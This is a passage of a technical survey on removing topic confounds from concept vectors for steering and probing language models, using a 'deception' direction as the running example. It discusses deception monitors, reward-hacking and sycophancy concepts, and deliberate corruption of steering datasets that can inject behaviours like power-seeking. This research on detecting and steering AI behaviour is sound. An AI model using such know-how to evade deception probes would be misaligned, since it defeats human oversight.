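Suppose the researcher keeps the original dataset and balances only the word "financial", which appears in 60 deceptive and 10 honest passages. Adding it to 50 more honest passages, perhaps by having the hikers meet a financial adviser, brings its gap to zero. But 70% of the deceptive passages are still about banking, compared with only 10% of the honest ones.

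The other banking words still shift the activations. For example, if ten words each move the activation by 0.3 along the topic axis, and each has a gap of 40 percentage points, the topic component is $10 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, as in the original vector. Balancing one of them lowers the component to 1.08 and raises the vector's cosine with the concept axis only from 0.64 to 0.68. Balancing all ten would still miss words the researcher had not listed and events, such as a transfer or a refused loan, that a passage can describe in many ways. It is therefore better to balance the settings and use the word counts to check the result.

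### Generating stories from a shared setup

The story pipeline of Scherbakov and colleagues automates much of this procedure. A person supplies one or two sentences of guidance for each concept and its opposite. For reward hacking, the guidance contrasts an agent that works towards the intended goal with one that finds a way to get credit without achieving it.

A language model uses this guidance to write the shared setups and paired stories described earlier. The pipeline combines every concept pair with each of five languages (English, Mandarin Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German) and ten genres, including diaries, letters, news reports, memos and fables. With ten setups for each combination and two generator models, there are $5 \times 10 \times 10 \times 2 = 1{,}000$ story pairs per concept. Language, genre, setup and generator therefore all have a gap of zero. The stories rarely name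 the concept, and in the median concept pair no story contains the name of its own side.

Text shared by both stories in a pair largely cancels out. In one experiment, Scherbakov and colleagues put the same header before both stories in each pair. The header explicitly named the concept and its opposite, and included the guidance. In three base models, the resulting vectors still had a mean cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 with the vectors from the stories alone.

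Varying the generator seems to matter more than varying the language or genre. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared the vector from one language with the vector from all the others, the median cosine was 0.95 to 0.96. For genres it was 0.91 to 0.92, and between the two generators it was 0.87. The genre vectors came from only 100 stories per side, so part of their difference is probably sampling noise.

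The pipeline lets the generator invent new setups for each concept. Sharing a setup balances the two sides, but most stories about fraud could still take place in a bank. Every request also includes the same two worked examples, a speech about universal and privileged access and a diary about finding causes and assigning blame. These could prime the generator, as the SNLI instructions may have primed the crowd workers. A fixed list of settings and a changing set of examples would reduce both risks.

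### Filtering for leakage and domain drift

AutoLexSteer, the pipeline of Wang and colleagues, generates more pairs of texts than it needs and discards most of them. Its vectors steer a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". Each text is a list of clues for guessing a word. Both lists in a pair might contain "money" and "finance", while only the "bank" list contains "teller" and only the "treasury" list contains "bonds". The shared clues serve the same purpose as the shared setup of a story.

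For each pair of words, GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists, and about 130 remain after four filters:

- A lexical filter rejects lists that contain either word, a variant or near-synonym of it, or an empty placeholder such as "thing". It also applies the length limit mentioned earlier.
- GPT-4o checks each pair for leakage and balance, and for whether both lists belong to the same domain. It judges each pair three times, and the pair stays only if it passes every time. An example of domain drift is a contrast between "airport" and "harbor" with clues from railway travel.
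- A separability test trains a linear probe on the model's activations and drops material on which the probe's AUROC is below 0.70.
- The last filter merges near-duplicates.

Wang and colleagues removed one filter at a time and steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 15 target words. A judge model scored each continuation from 0 to 2 for how clearly it moved to the target word. The score and the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, should both stay low on unrelated text.

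| Filters | Score, text suited to the target word | Score, text suited to the related word | Score, unrelated text | Perplexity rise, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.28 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Without lexical filter | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Without GPT-4o check | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Without separability test | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Without merging duplicates | 1.26 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

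The leakage and domain checks helped, but the separability test helped most. The ablation may understate the value of checking for leakage, because the GPT-4o check still screens for it when the lexical filter is removed.

Of the four tests, the separability test carries the greatest risk of contextual bias, because it favours lists that differ in domain, which are easier to separate. The pipeline runs it after the domain check, which limits this risk, but a domain shift that GPT-4o misses would help a pair pass. The test also penalises subtle concepts. Word pairs with abstract targets such as "ambiguity" and "luck" generally had lower AUROCs than those with concrete targets.

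A leakage filter can also remove the concept itself. When Wang and colleagues used the method for behaviours, they switched off the check for near-synonyms because it rejected legitimate clues, such as "truthful" for honesty. An automatic filter does not distinguish words that belong to the concept from words that leak the label, so a person should read a sample of what it rejects.

### Opposite, neutral and random negatives

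Suppose a positive text is about a caller who poses as the bank's security team. An opposite text would be about a caller who really is from the bank and tells the truth, a neutral text might describe the bank's opening hours, and a random text could be a recipe. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) describes another kind, the "hard negatives" of the AxBench benchmark, which stay close to the topic but avoid the concept. If the concept is references to JSON, a data format, a hard negative is code that manipulates data structures without mentioning JSON.

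Random negatives can make the setting predict the label again, even after settings have been crossed with labels. If half of the positive texts concern banking and 1% of the random negatives do, the share of texts about banking differs by 49 percentage points between the two groups. Random texts are more useful for testing how often a finished probe raises false alarms on ordinary text.

Opposite and neutral negatives give different directions even when the topics match. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, wrote several versions of a sentence for each of 24 topics per concept. In one sentiment topic, for example, the writer found a film engaging, found it dull, just watched it in the evening, or had no strong feelings about it.

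They computed a difference-in-means vector from some topics and tested it on the others. The "match" in the table is the fraction of the squared length of the left-out topics' difference-in-means vector that lies along the first vector. To measure the "effect", they added vectors of equal length to activations and recorded the change in the score of a classifier trained to tell positive texts from opposite ones. The values are averages over five models.

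| Positive texts | Negative texts | Match | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Criticism | 28% | 0.29 |
| Praise | Neutral description | 42% | 0.07 |
| Praise | No strong feelings | 71% | 0.06 |
| Left-leaning policy view | Right-leaning view | 13% | 0.38 |
| Left-leaning policy view | Neutral description | 61% | 0.03 |
| Left-leaning policy view | Undecided | 59% | 0.06 |
| Depressive symptom | Flourishing | 24% | 0.22 |
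| Depressive symptom | Ordinary functioning | 32% | 0.09 |
| Depressive symptom | Symptom explicitly absent | 67% | 0.03 |

For all three concepts, the neutral or absent references gave vectors that agreed better with new topics but separated the concept from its opposite much less, probably because of how the references were worded. The left-leaning example begins "I favor", whereas the neutral one reports that people are discussing proposals, so the vector may largely represent having a preference. In Qwen, adding this vector even moved the score slightly to the right. Sentences about an absent symptom all deny it in much the same way, which would give a consistent direction on any topic.

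The classifier was trained on positive and opposite texts, which favours vectors from the same contrast. The small effects therefore show that the directions differ, but not that neutral references are worse for every purpose. They also show that a neutral reference can match a text's topic without matching its sentence form. If the researcher wants a direction for political leaning rather than for expressing an opinion, the neutral reference for "I favor expanding public health coverage" should also begin with "I" and express an attitude.

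Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted some sets of 20 directions to sentences that expressed a sentiment or political view, and others to neutral sentences on the same topics. They then measured how much of the difference between opposite views on a left-out topic each set captured. The sets fitted to sentences with a view captured more in all 40 settings, but the neutral sets captured 28 to 66% as much, depending on the model and concept. A good part of what such directions capture therefore doesn't require anyone to express the view. This was the study's closest test to a comparison of matched and independently collected texts for the same concept, which it did not include.

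The choice of negative matters even when all the candidates are closely related to the target word. Wang and colleagues computed vectors towards "bank" from "treasury", "lender" and three other words. The cosines between these vectors were only about 0.3 to 0.4, and the results for "clinic" and "guilt" were similar. Averaging the five vectors for each target raised the mean steering score on text suited to the target from 1.28 to 1.46. When a concept has several plausible opposites, as deception has honesty and admitting ignorance, averaging over them makes the direction depend less on any one.

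Experiments on introspection raise the same issue. In these experiments, researchers add a concept vector to a model's activations and ask the model to report any change. The vector for a word $w$ is typically the activation for that word minus the mean over a set $X$ of other words. With a different set $X'$, the vector changes by

$$v_{w,X'} - v_{w,X} = m_X - m_{X'},$$

where $m_X$ and $m_{X'}$ are the means of the two sets. The word $w$ does not appear on the right, so every concept vector in the experiment shifts by the same amount. Large random samples from one vocabulary would give almost the same mean, but a set of concrete nouns and a set of abstract ones might not. If the model's reports change with the set, the set is responsible for part of them. A researcher can check by repeating the experiment with two or three sets of different kinds.

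### Rewriting real texts

Researchers who already have real texts can rewrite them instead of inventing pairs. The practice comes from text classification, where Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues asked people to revise a text so that the opposite label applied, changing as little else as possible. They called the result counterfactually augmented data. In a dataset for finding a concept direction, the original and its revision form a matched pair.

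If every deceptive passage is an original and every honest one is a revision, the direction also captures signs of revision, such as a smoother style or a sentence that fits badly. These signs cancel out if half the pairs start from a deceptive original and half from an honest one, provided that both kinds of revision leave the same signs. Similarly, when a model writes both stories in one reply, the second may be shorter or echo the first, so the deceptive story should come first in half the pairs.

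### Forced pairs and a generator's habits

Some settings do not suit both labels. A stranger who calls to ask for a password is easy to write as a fraudster but hard to write as an honest person without a long explanation. If many honest passages contain such explanations, the explanations become another difference between the classes.

Readers who don't know the labels can help detect this problem by rating how natural each passage sounds. If the average rating differs between the classes, the problem affects the vector, while a few odd passages in both classes largely cancel out. Moving the point where the stories diverge often helps. For example, an honest caller might ask the customer to call back on the number printed on the card. If no honest version works, the researcher should drop the setting or replace it with a similar one.

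A generator's word habits are harder to avoid because they can recur in every setting. The apologies in the stories about admitting an error may be one of these habits. Adding a second generator dilutes a habit only if the second generator doesn't share it. If one generator makes all its deceptive stories urgent and the other makes none urgent, the gap for urgency falls from 100 to 50 points. If urgency produces a shift twice as large as the concept's, the remaining urgency component is still as long as the concept's own.

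A better remedy is to treat the habit as another setting. Once the researcher has found the urgency through word counts, they can ask for it in both stories of half the pairs and in neither story of the rest. An honest story can be as urgent as one about a fraudulent call if, for example, a character warns others about a gas leak.

Testing across generators cannot rule out habits that the generators share. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted vectors from one generator's stories and used them to score the other's, with a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998, but stories from both generators might contain apologies in the same places. The final test set should therefore include texts that people wrote.

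Scherbakov and colleagues also searched 128,000 chats and 128,000 web passages for natural examples of each concept. A judge model checked up to 128 of the highest-scoring texts for each side of a concept. In each of three model families, at least 920 of the 1,036 concept pairs had 64 or more confirmed examples in one of the two collections. This is good evidence that the vectors work outside generated stories, but it is a weak test for contextual bias. On the biased vector $(1, 1.2)$, deceptive banking passages score highest, so a search that examined only the top results could find only real deception and miss the lower-scoring passages about honest bank clerks.

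### Settings that belong to the concept

Money is a context word for deception, but some kind of gain is close to essential to fraud. To decide whether a feature belongs to the concept, the researcher can try to write the two missing combinations: a text with the concept but not the feature, and a text with the feature but not the concept.

| Target concept | Feature | Concept without the feature | Feature without the concept | What to do |
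|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Money | A child hides a broken vase | A clerk explains a fee | Cross it with both labels |
| Deception | Urgency | A builder conceals damp | A neighbour reports a gas leak | Cross it with both labels |
| Deception | Someone may come to believe something false | Not possible under the definition | A guide makes an honest mistake | Include it in some honest texts |
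| Fraud | Money or other gain | Not possible under the definition | A shop makes a fair sale | Include it in all texts |

A feature is context if the concept can occur without it and it can occur without the concept, however often the two appear together. If the concept cannot occur without the feature, the feature is part of the concept's definition, but it should still appear among the negatives. For example, if the negatives for fraud never involve money, the fraud direction could simply detect money. Honest mistakes are similarly useful negatives for deception, because without them the direction might represent error instead of deceit.

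When every text involves money, the direction represents what distinguishes fraud from honest trade and has no money component. It may therefore give a lie about a hike the same score as a fraudulent sale. A researcher who needs to separate the two can use a second direction to score money and require both scores to be high. The two conditions stay separate, so the researcher can change the cut-off for one without affecting the other.

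Balancing discards some useful information, because texts about fraud involve money more often than random texts do. This is why the linear discriminant did better than the pure concept axis on passages with the same mix as the biased dataset. A monitor that will only see such a mix can use this information, but it is safer to include it as a separate score than to build it into a direction called "deception", because the researcher can adjust the score without rebuilding the direction if the mix changes.

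Even after this exercise, it may be unclear whether some features belong to the concept. The researcher can build the dataset twice, once with the feature crossed with both labels and once with it only in the positive examples, and compare how the two directions score the disputed passages. If the scores hardly differ, the choice matters little for that model. If they differ more, the researcher should choose the version that fits the intended use and state the choice in the definition of the concept.

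## Removing context from a direction already extracted

A researcher can't always write new passages, because the texts may be records of real incidents or only the finished vector may be available. The researcher can still remove much of the context from the direction, but each method requires additional information, such as the topic of every passage, the direction of the topic, or examples of other concepts.

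### Averaging within topics

If every passage has a topic label, the researcher can compute the difference in means separately for each topic and average the results:

$$v_{\text{within}} = \sum_k w_k\,(\mu_{+,k} - \mu_{-,k}), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

where $\mu_{+,k}$ and $\mu_{-,k}$ are the mean activations of the positive and negative texts on topic $k$. In the invented dataset, the banking passages give $(1, 2) - (0, 2) = (1, 0)$ and the other passages give $(1, 0) - (0, 0) = (1, 0)$. Any weights then produce $(1, 0)$, whereas the ordinary difference in means was $(1, 1.2)$.

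The price is extra noise, because the vector now depends heavily on the 20 honest banking passages. With equal weights, its noise variance is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{140} + \tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{60} + \tfrac{1}{180}\right) = 0.020$$

times that of a single passage, compared with 0.010 for the ordinary difference in means. The repaired vector is about as noisy as one from 100 passages per class. Making each weight proportional to $n_+n_-/(n_+ + n_-)$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the topic's numbers of positive and negative texts, gives banking a weight of 0.28 and lowers the variance to 0.016. Equal weights are still the better choice if deception shifts activations differently in each setting and the direction should represent all settings equally.

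The method needs passages with both labels in every topic. Without any honest banking passages, the researcher would have to leave banking out, and the direction would come entirely from other settings. The method also doesn't remove imbalances within a topic, such as when the passages grouped under "other settings" are about hiking for one label and house sales for the other.

Errors in the topic labels do surprisingly large damage. Suppose a random 10% of the labels are wrong. Among the passages labelled as banking, 95% of the deceptive ones are really about banking, but only 50% of the honest ones are, because so few honest passages are about banking. Among the passages not labelled as banking, 21% of the deceptive ones and 1% of the honest ones are really about banking. With equal weights, the vector keeps a topic component of 0.65, more than half of the original 1.2. This error rate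 is realistic, since ChatGPT's topic labels for the restaurant reviews of Zhou and colleagues were about 90% accurate. It makes sense to check the labels by hand in the smallest group, which here has only 36 passages.

### Projecting out a topic direction

If $u$ is a vector of length 1 along the topic direction, the researcher can subtract the part of $v$ that lies along it:

$$v' = v - (u \cdot v)\,u.$$

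With $u = (0, 1)$, the vector $(1, 1.2)$ becomes $(1, 0)$. To remove several topics, the researcher replaces the topic directions with mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, then subtracts the component along each. This correction restored the steering score in the planted-topic experiment.

The researcher can estimate the topic direction from other texts, for example by comparing honest passages about banking with honest passages on other subjects. Projection can therefore correct a vector even when every deceptive passage and no honest one is about banking, so that the original data cannot separate deception from banking. Projection also turns the vector $(1, 2)$ from such a dataset into $(1, 0)$.

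So far the concept and topic axes have been at right angles. Suppose instead that they have a cosine of 0.3, perhaps because the model has often read about bank fraud. If $c$ is a vector of length 1 along the concept and $v = c + \beta u$, then for any amount of contamination $\beta$,

$$v' = c - 0.3\,u, \qquad \lVert v'\rVert = \sqrt{1 - 0.3^2} = 0.954.$$

The component along the concept drops from 1 to 0.91, and the cosine with the concept is 0.954. In general, this cosine is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the concept and topic directions. The loss is small at $\rho = 0.3$, but the cosine falls to 0.8 at $\rho = 0.6$ and to 0.44 at $\rho = 0.9$.

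For scoring, $v'$ can be better than the concept direction $c$. If banking shifts activations by $2u$, a banking passage scores 0.6 higher along $c$ than an equally deceptive passage on another subject, but the two score the same along $v'$. Steering with $v'$ adds the full shift for deception but also subtracts some banking. Averaging within topics would give $c$, which doesn't subtract banking, so it is the better fix for a steering vector when the labels make this possible.

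### Concept erasure and its limits

Work on the closely related problem of concept erasure tries to change the activations so that a linear classifier can no longer predict some property from them. The property is often a person's gender, but it could be the topic of a text.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the property, projects the activations onto the space perpendicular to the classifier's weights, and repeats. One round is often not enough because other directions can also predict the property. But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two group means protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed the rest of the space less, although INLP did better on one test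 of gender bias.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all groups have the same mean activation. For a property with two values, it is therefore enough to remove the difference $\Delta$ between the group means. The paper's method, also called LEACE, does this with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For two groups its formula reduces to

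$$h' = h - \Delta\,\frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of all the activations. The method moves each activation along $\Delta$, but a covariance-corrected filter, like the one in Fisher's discriminant, determines how far. The projection is therefore usually oblique, meaning that it does not move activations at right angles to the space they end up in.

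Both kinds of projection can remove part of the concept if $\Delta$ comes from the biased dataset, where the difference between all the banking passages and all the others was $(0.625, 2)$. Projecting this direction out of $(1, 1.2)$ leaves $(0.57, -0.18)$, so the vector has lost 43% of its concept component and now points slightly away from banking. With the noise used earlier, LEACE leaves $(0.59, -0.11)$. Both results still have high cosines with the concept axis (0.95 and 0.98), but any other contamination in the vector keeps its full length, so it is now larger relative to the concept component.

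He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. In terms of the example, suppose an erasure method gives banking and other passages the same mean within each label. Deception makes up 87.5% of the banking passages and 25% of the others, so the overall means of the two topics still differ by

$$(0.875 - 0.25)\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

This is zero only if the deceptive and honest means are equal, which would also remove the deception signal. A method that equalises the overall means must therefore either destroy the linear signal for deception or leave banking detectable among passages with the same label. In the two-axis example, LEACE leaves a single axis on which deception adds 0.96 and banking subtracts 0.60. A probe on this axis would systematically score deceptive passages about banking too low.

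He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes the differences within each label instead. In the example, both differences are $(0, 2)$, so the repaired vector is $(1, 0)$. Like averaging within topics, TC-LEACE needs examples of all four combinations of topic and label.

The experiments used image embeddings, the equivalent of text activations. In hospital chest X-rays, He and colleagues tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. After ordinary LEACE, the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE had lost, without making the tube much easier to detect. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, its advantage was greatest when the two attributes were strongly associated. These results support estimating the topic direction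 within labels, but He and colleagues did not test language models or steering.

LEACE guarantees that a linear probe for the erased property performs at chance on the data used to fit the method, so testing a probe on that data is uninformative. A better test is to look for the topic in new passages, separately among the deceptive and the honest ones. A non-linear classifier may still find it, as *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows with a small two-dimensional example. The later layers of a language model might use such information even though a linear probe can't.

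### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Projection requires a known topic direction. Contrastive Covariance Steering, the method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, instead uses texts that express other concepts to infer which directions to remove. It starts with the grand mean, which is the average of all the class means, and the displacement of the target class $T$ from it:

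$$\mu_G = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\mu_c, \qquad \delta_T = \mu_T - \mu_G.$$

Next, it computes a scatter matrix for each class,

$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}(h_{c,i} - \mu_G)(h_{c,i} - \mu_G)^\top = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top.$$

For any direction $q$ of length 1, $q^\top S_c\,q$ is the average squared distance of the class's activations from the grand mean along $q$. This distance is large if the class varies along $q$ or if its mean is far from the grand mean. The method then subtracts the average scatter of the other classes, multiplied by a weight $r$:

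$$A_T = S_T - \frac{r}{|C|-1}\sum_{c \neq T} S_c.$$

The eigenvectors of $A_T$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the target's scatter most exceeds the weighted scatter of the others. With the top $k$ eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $Q$, the steering vector is the part of the displacement that lies in their span:

$$v_T = QQ^\top\delta_T.$$

All this takes one eigendecomposition and no topic labels. But it works only if the unwanted variation also occurs in the other classes. To see this in the two-axis model, suppose 70% of the deceptive passages are about banking and there are many other classes, none of which involves deception. The grand mean is then practically the mean of these other classes. With equal noise in every direction and $k = 1$, the cosines with the concept axis are:

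| Banking in the other classes | Weight $r$ | Cosine before projection | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of texts | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 30% of texts | 10 | 0.78 | 0.995 |
| None | Any | 0.58 | 0.48 |

A high enough weight removes nearly all of the banking component from the vector, provided that banking also occurs in the other classes. If it occurs only in the deceptive passages, the method has no banking component to subtract at any weight, and the projection makes the vector worse because those passages vary most along the banking axis.

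A single contrastive dataset is not enough either. With the invented deceptive passages as the target, the honest ones as the only other class, and $r = 1$,

$$A_T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading eigenvector is the banking axis, so with $k = 1$ the repaired "deception" vector would contain only banking. The two classes are equally far from the grand mean along the concept axis, so their scatter along it cancels.

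The paper's experiments also show that the method needs several other classes. On 20 AxBench concepts, adding texts for 5 to 10 other concepts to the usual negative texts clearly improved the scores. The average score peaked at 0.814 with 20 added concepts and declined with 50. The added texts need not involve deception, but at least some should be about banking.

The paper compares the method with six other ways of steering, in three models and on four benchmarks, and it scored highest in all 12 combinations. On AxBench its lead over the next best steering method was 48 to 70%, but on personality traits in Llama-3.1-8B it was only 83.1 to 82.9. The results for Gemma-2-9B are:

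| Method | TruthfulQA (0–100) | AxBench (0–2) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, $k = 32$, $r = 1$ | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

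The fixed settings give the fairer comparison, because the tuned version sets $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept and the difference in means has neither parameter. With them, the method still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations. On AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any steering method.

Not all of the gains come from removing shared variation. Centring on the grand mean also helped, and the projection added 0.17 to 0.19 points on AxBench to vectors that were already centred this way. In 5 of the 21 combinations of model and emotion, tuning selected $r = 0$, which ignores the scatter of the other classes. The projection then keeps only the directions in which the target class has the most scatter. A high benchmark score therefore does not prove that the method has removed a context.

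### Selecting sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into parts, some of which people can interpret. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained several on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the features' directions to reconstruct the activation:

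$$f_j(h) = \max(0,\; w_j \cdot h + b_j), \qquad \hat h = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(h)\,d_j.$$

Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the encoder's weights and constant for feature $j$, $d_j$ is the feature's direction, and $b_0$ is a constant vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, so only a few features are active at a time. In Claude, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per input token. The learned features included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and deception. If banking and deception have separate features in a model, the researcher can change one without changing the other.

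Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, select features automatically. They give each feature the score

$$s_j = \frac{|\bar f_{j,+} - \bar f_{j,-}|}{\sigma_{j,+}^2 + \sigma_{j,-}^2},$$

where $\bar f_{j,+}$ and $\sigma_{j,+}^2$ are the mean and variance of the feature's activity on the positive texts, and likewise for the negative ones. They then multiply the activity of the $k$ highest-scoring features by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, and compute the concept vector from the altered activations. They also add the reconstruction error back, so for a difference in means the result is

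$$v' = v + (m - 1)\sum_{j \in \text{top } k}(\bar f_{j,+} - \bar f_{j,-})\,d_j.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues report gains of 4 to 16 percentage points in steering success. Success here is the share of test answers with the desired behaviour, minus the same share without steering. The results for the difference in means are:

| Concept | Success before | Success after | Relevance before | Relevance after |
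|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% | 7.10 | 7.52 |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% | 9.27 | 8.86 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 12% | 18% | 7.83 | 7.62 |
| Positive Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% | 7.10 | 7.35 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 20% | 36% | 6.05 | 5.44 |
| Positive Twitter posts | −2% | 2% | 6.38 | 6.39 |

The gain for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes) is 2 points, below the reported range. Each concept had 50 test questions, so 2 points is one answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference in means gained 4 points on one concept and 2 on two others, stayed the same on two, and lost 2 on the last. Zhao and colleagues tried up to seven values of $k$ and five of $m$ on Llama. If they chose among these settings using the same 50 questions, part of the gain may come from that choice.

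For contextual bias, the larger problem is that the score rewards any feature that separates the classes. Suppose one feature has an activity of 1 on banking passages and 0 on all others. In the invented dataset, its score is $0.6/(0.21 + 0.09) = 2.0$. A less reliable deception feature, active in 60% of deceptive and 10% of honest passages, scores $0.5/(0.24 + 0.09) = 1.5$. With $k = 1$, the method would select the banking feature. If the feature's direction is $(0, 2)$ and $m = 10$, the repaired vector is

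$$v' = (1, 1.2) + 9 \times 0.6 \times (0, 2) = (1, 12),$$

which is almost entirely banking. The experiments could not have revealed this, because they measured the target behaviour and the answer's relevance but did not count context words.

The score also depends on a feature's scale. If a feature's activity were halved on every text, the difference in the numerator would halve but the variances would fall to a quarter, so the score would double. Features can therefore rank high just because their activity is generally weak. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the variance would avoid this, but it would not distinguish context from concept.

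A researcher can avoid amplifying the context by inspecting the features with the largest class differences. Reading texts that activate each feature strongly usually shows what it responds to. Having chosen a set $B$ of context features, the researcher removes their contribution:

$$v' = v - \sum_{j \in B}(\bar f_{j,+} - \bar f_{j,-})\,d_j.$$

In the example, deleting the banking feature gives $(1, 1.2) - 0.6 \times (0, 2) = (1, 0)$. The researcher must judge which features to delete, and a feature for urgency would raise the same question as the word "urgent" did in the word counts. A topic can also be spread over many features, or be partly missing from them. Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete, and their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Any banking information that the features miss would stay in the vector.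 The method also requires a sparse autoencoder trained on the relevant model and layer, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

### Robust averaging

Robust averaging is meant for datasets in which a minority of examples are wrong. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted datasets for six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth. They used 800 training pairs per behaviour and steered three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

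Steering mostly tolerated corruption of up to 10 to 20% of the pairs, and the formula for the mean shows why. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the pairs have their labels swapped, the vector becomes $(1 - 2\epsilon)v$ on average, which is shorter but has the same direction. If pairs for another behaviour replace them, the vector becomes

$$v' = (1 - \epsilon)\,v + \epsilon\,v_{\text{other}}.$$

When the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the corrupted vector still has a cosine of 0.97 with the original at 20% corruption, and 0.92 at 30%. But Anderson and colleagues found that steering often increased the injected behaviour too, and that this could go unnoticed because the intended behaviour changed little.

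One remedy replaces each class's ordinary mean with an estimator by Lee and Valiant. The estimator uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data, then averages again, giving examples outside that part less weight the further away they are. With up to about 30% corruption, this removed most of the damage from random text and swapped labels. It also worked well when the direction of the injected behaviour was roughly opposite to that of the intended one. Other robust estimators helped less, and some found no outliers. Computing the estimate from the differences within pairs was no more reliable.

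The estimator was least reliable when the two behaviours were similar. In one case, Anderson and colleagues added power-seeking examples to a dataset for wealth-seeking, and the robust vector was closer to power-seeking than the ordinary vector was. The estimator had treated some of the wealth-seeking examples as outliers.

Contextual bias can cause the same mistake, because the context may be typical of its class. The deceptive passages in the invented dataset average 1.4 along the topic axis. Banking passages lie 0.6 from that average and the others lie 1.4 from it, so a robust estimator would give less weight to the others, such as the passage about the builder who plasters over damp. Among the honest passages, it would give less weight to those about bank clerks. If it discarded both minorities, the vector would change from $(1, 1.2)$ to $(1, 2)$, and its cosine with the concept axis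 would drop from 0.64 to 0.45. In several thousand dimensions, noise may account for most of each passage's distance from the average, so the estimator would change little. Robust averaging is useful against a few stray passages, such as 5% on an unrelated subject, but it can't correct a difference in context between typical deceptive and typical honest passages.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Information needed | When it fails |
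|---|---|---|
| Average within topics | Topic labels, and both labels in every topic | A combination is missing, the topic labels contain errors, or a topic hides a further imbalance |
| Project out the topic | A topic direction, preferably from texts with the same label | The concept and topic directions are close, or the estimated topic direction contains the concept |
| TC-LEACE | Topic labels and all four combinations of topic and label | A combination is missing, or a non-linear method can still detect the topic |
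| Contrastive Covariance Steering | Texts for several other concepts | The topic occurs only in the target class |
| Amplify top-scoring sparse-autoencoder features | A sparse autoencoder for the model and layer | A context feature separates the classes well |
| Delete context features by hand | A sparse autoencoder and a person to inspect its features | The topic is spread over many features or missing from them, or the person misjudges a feature |
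| Robust averaging | A majority of good examples in each class | The context is typical of its class, or the bad examples resemble the good ones |
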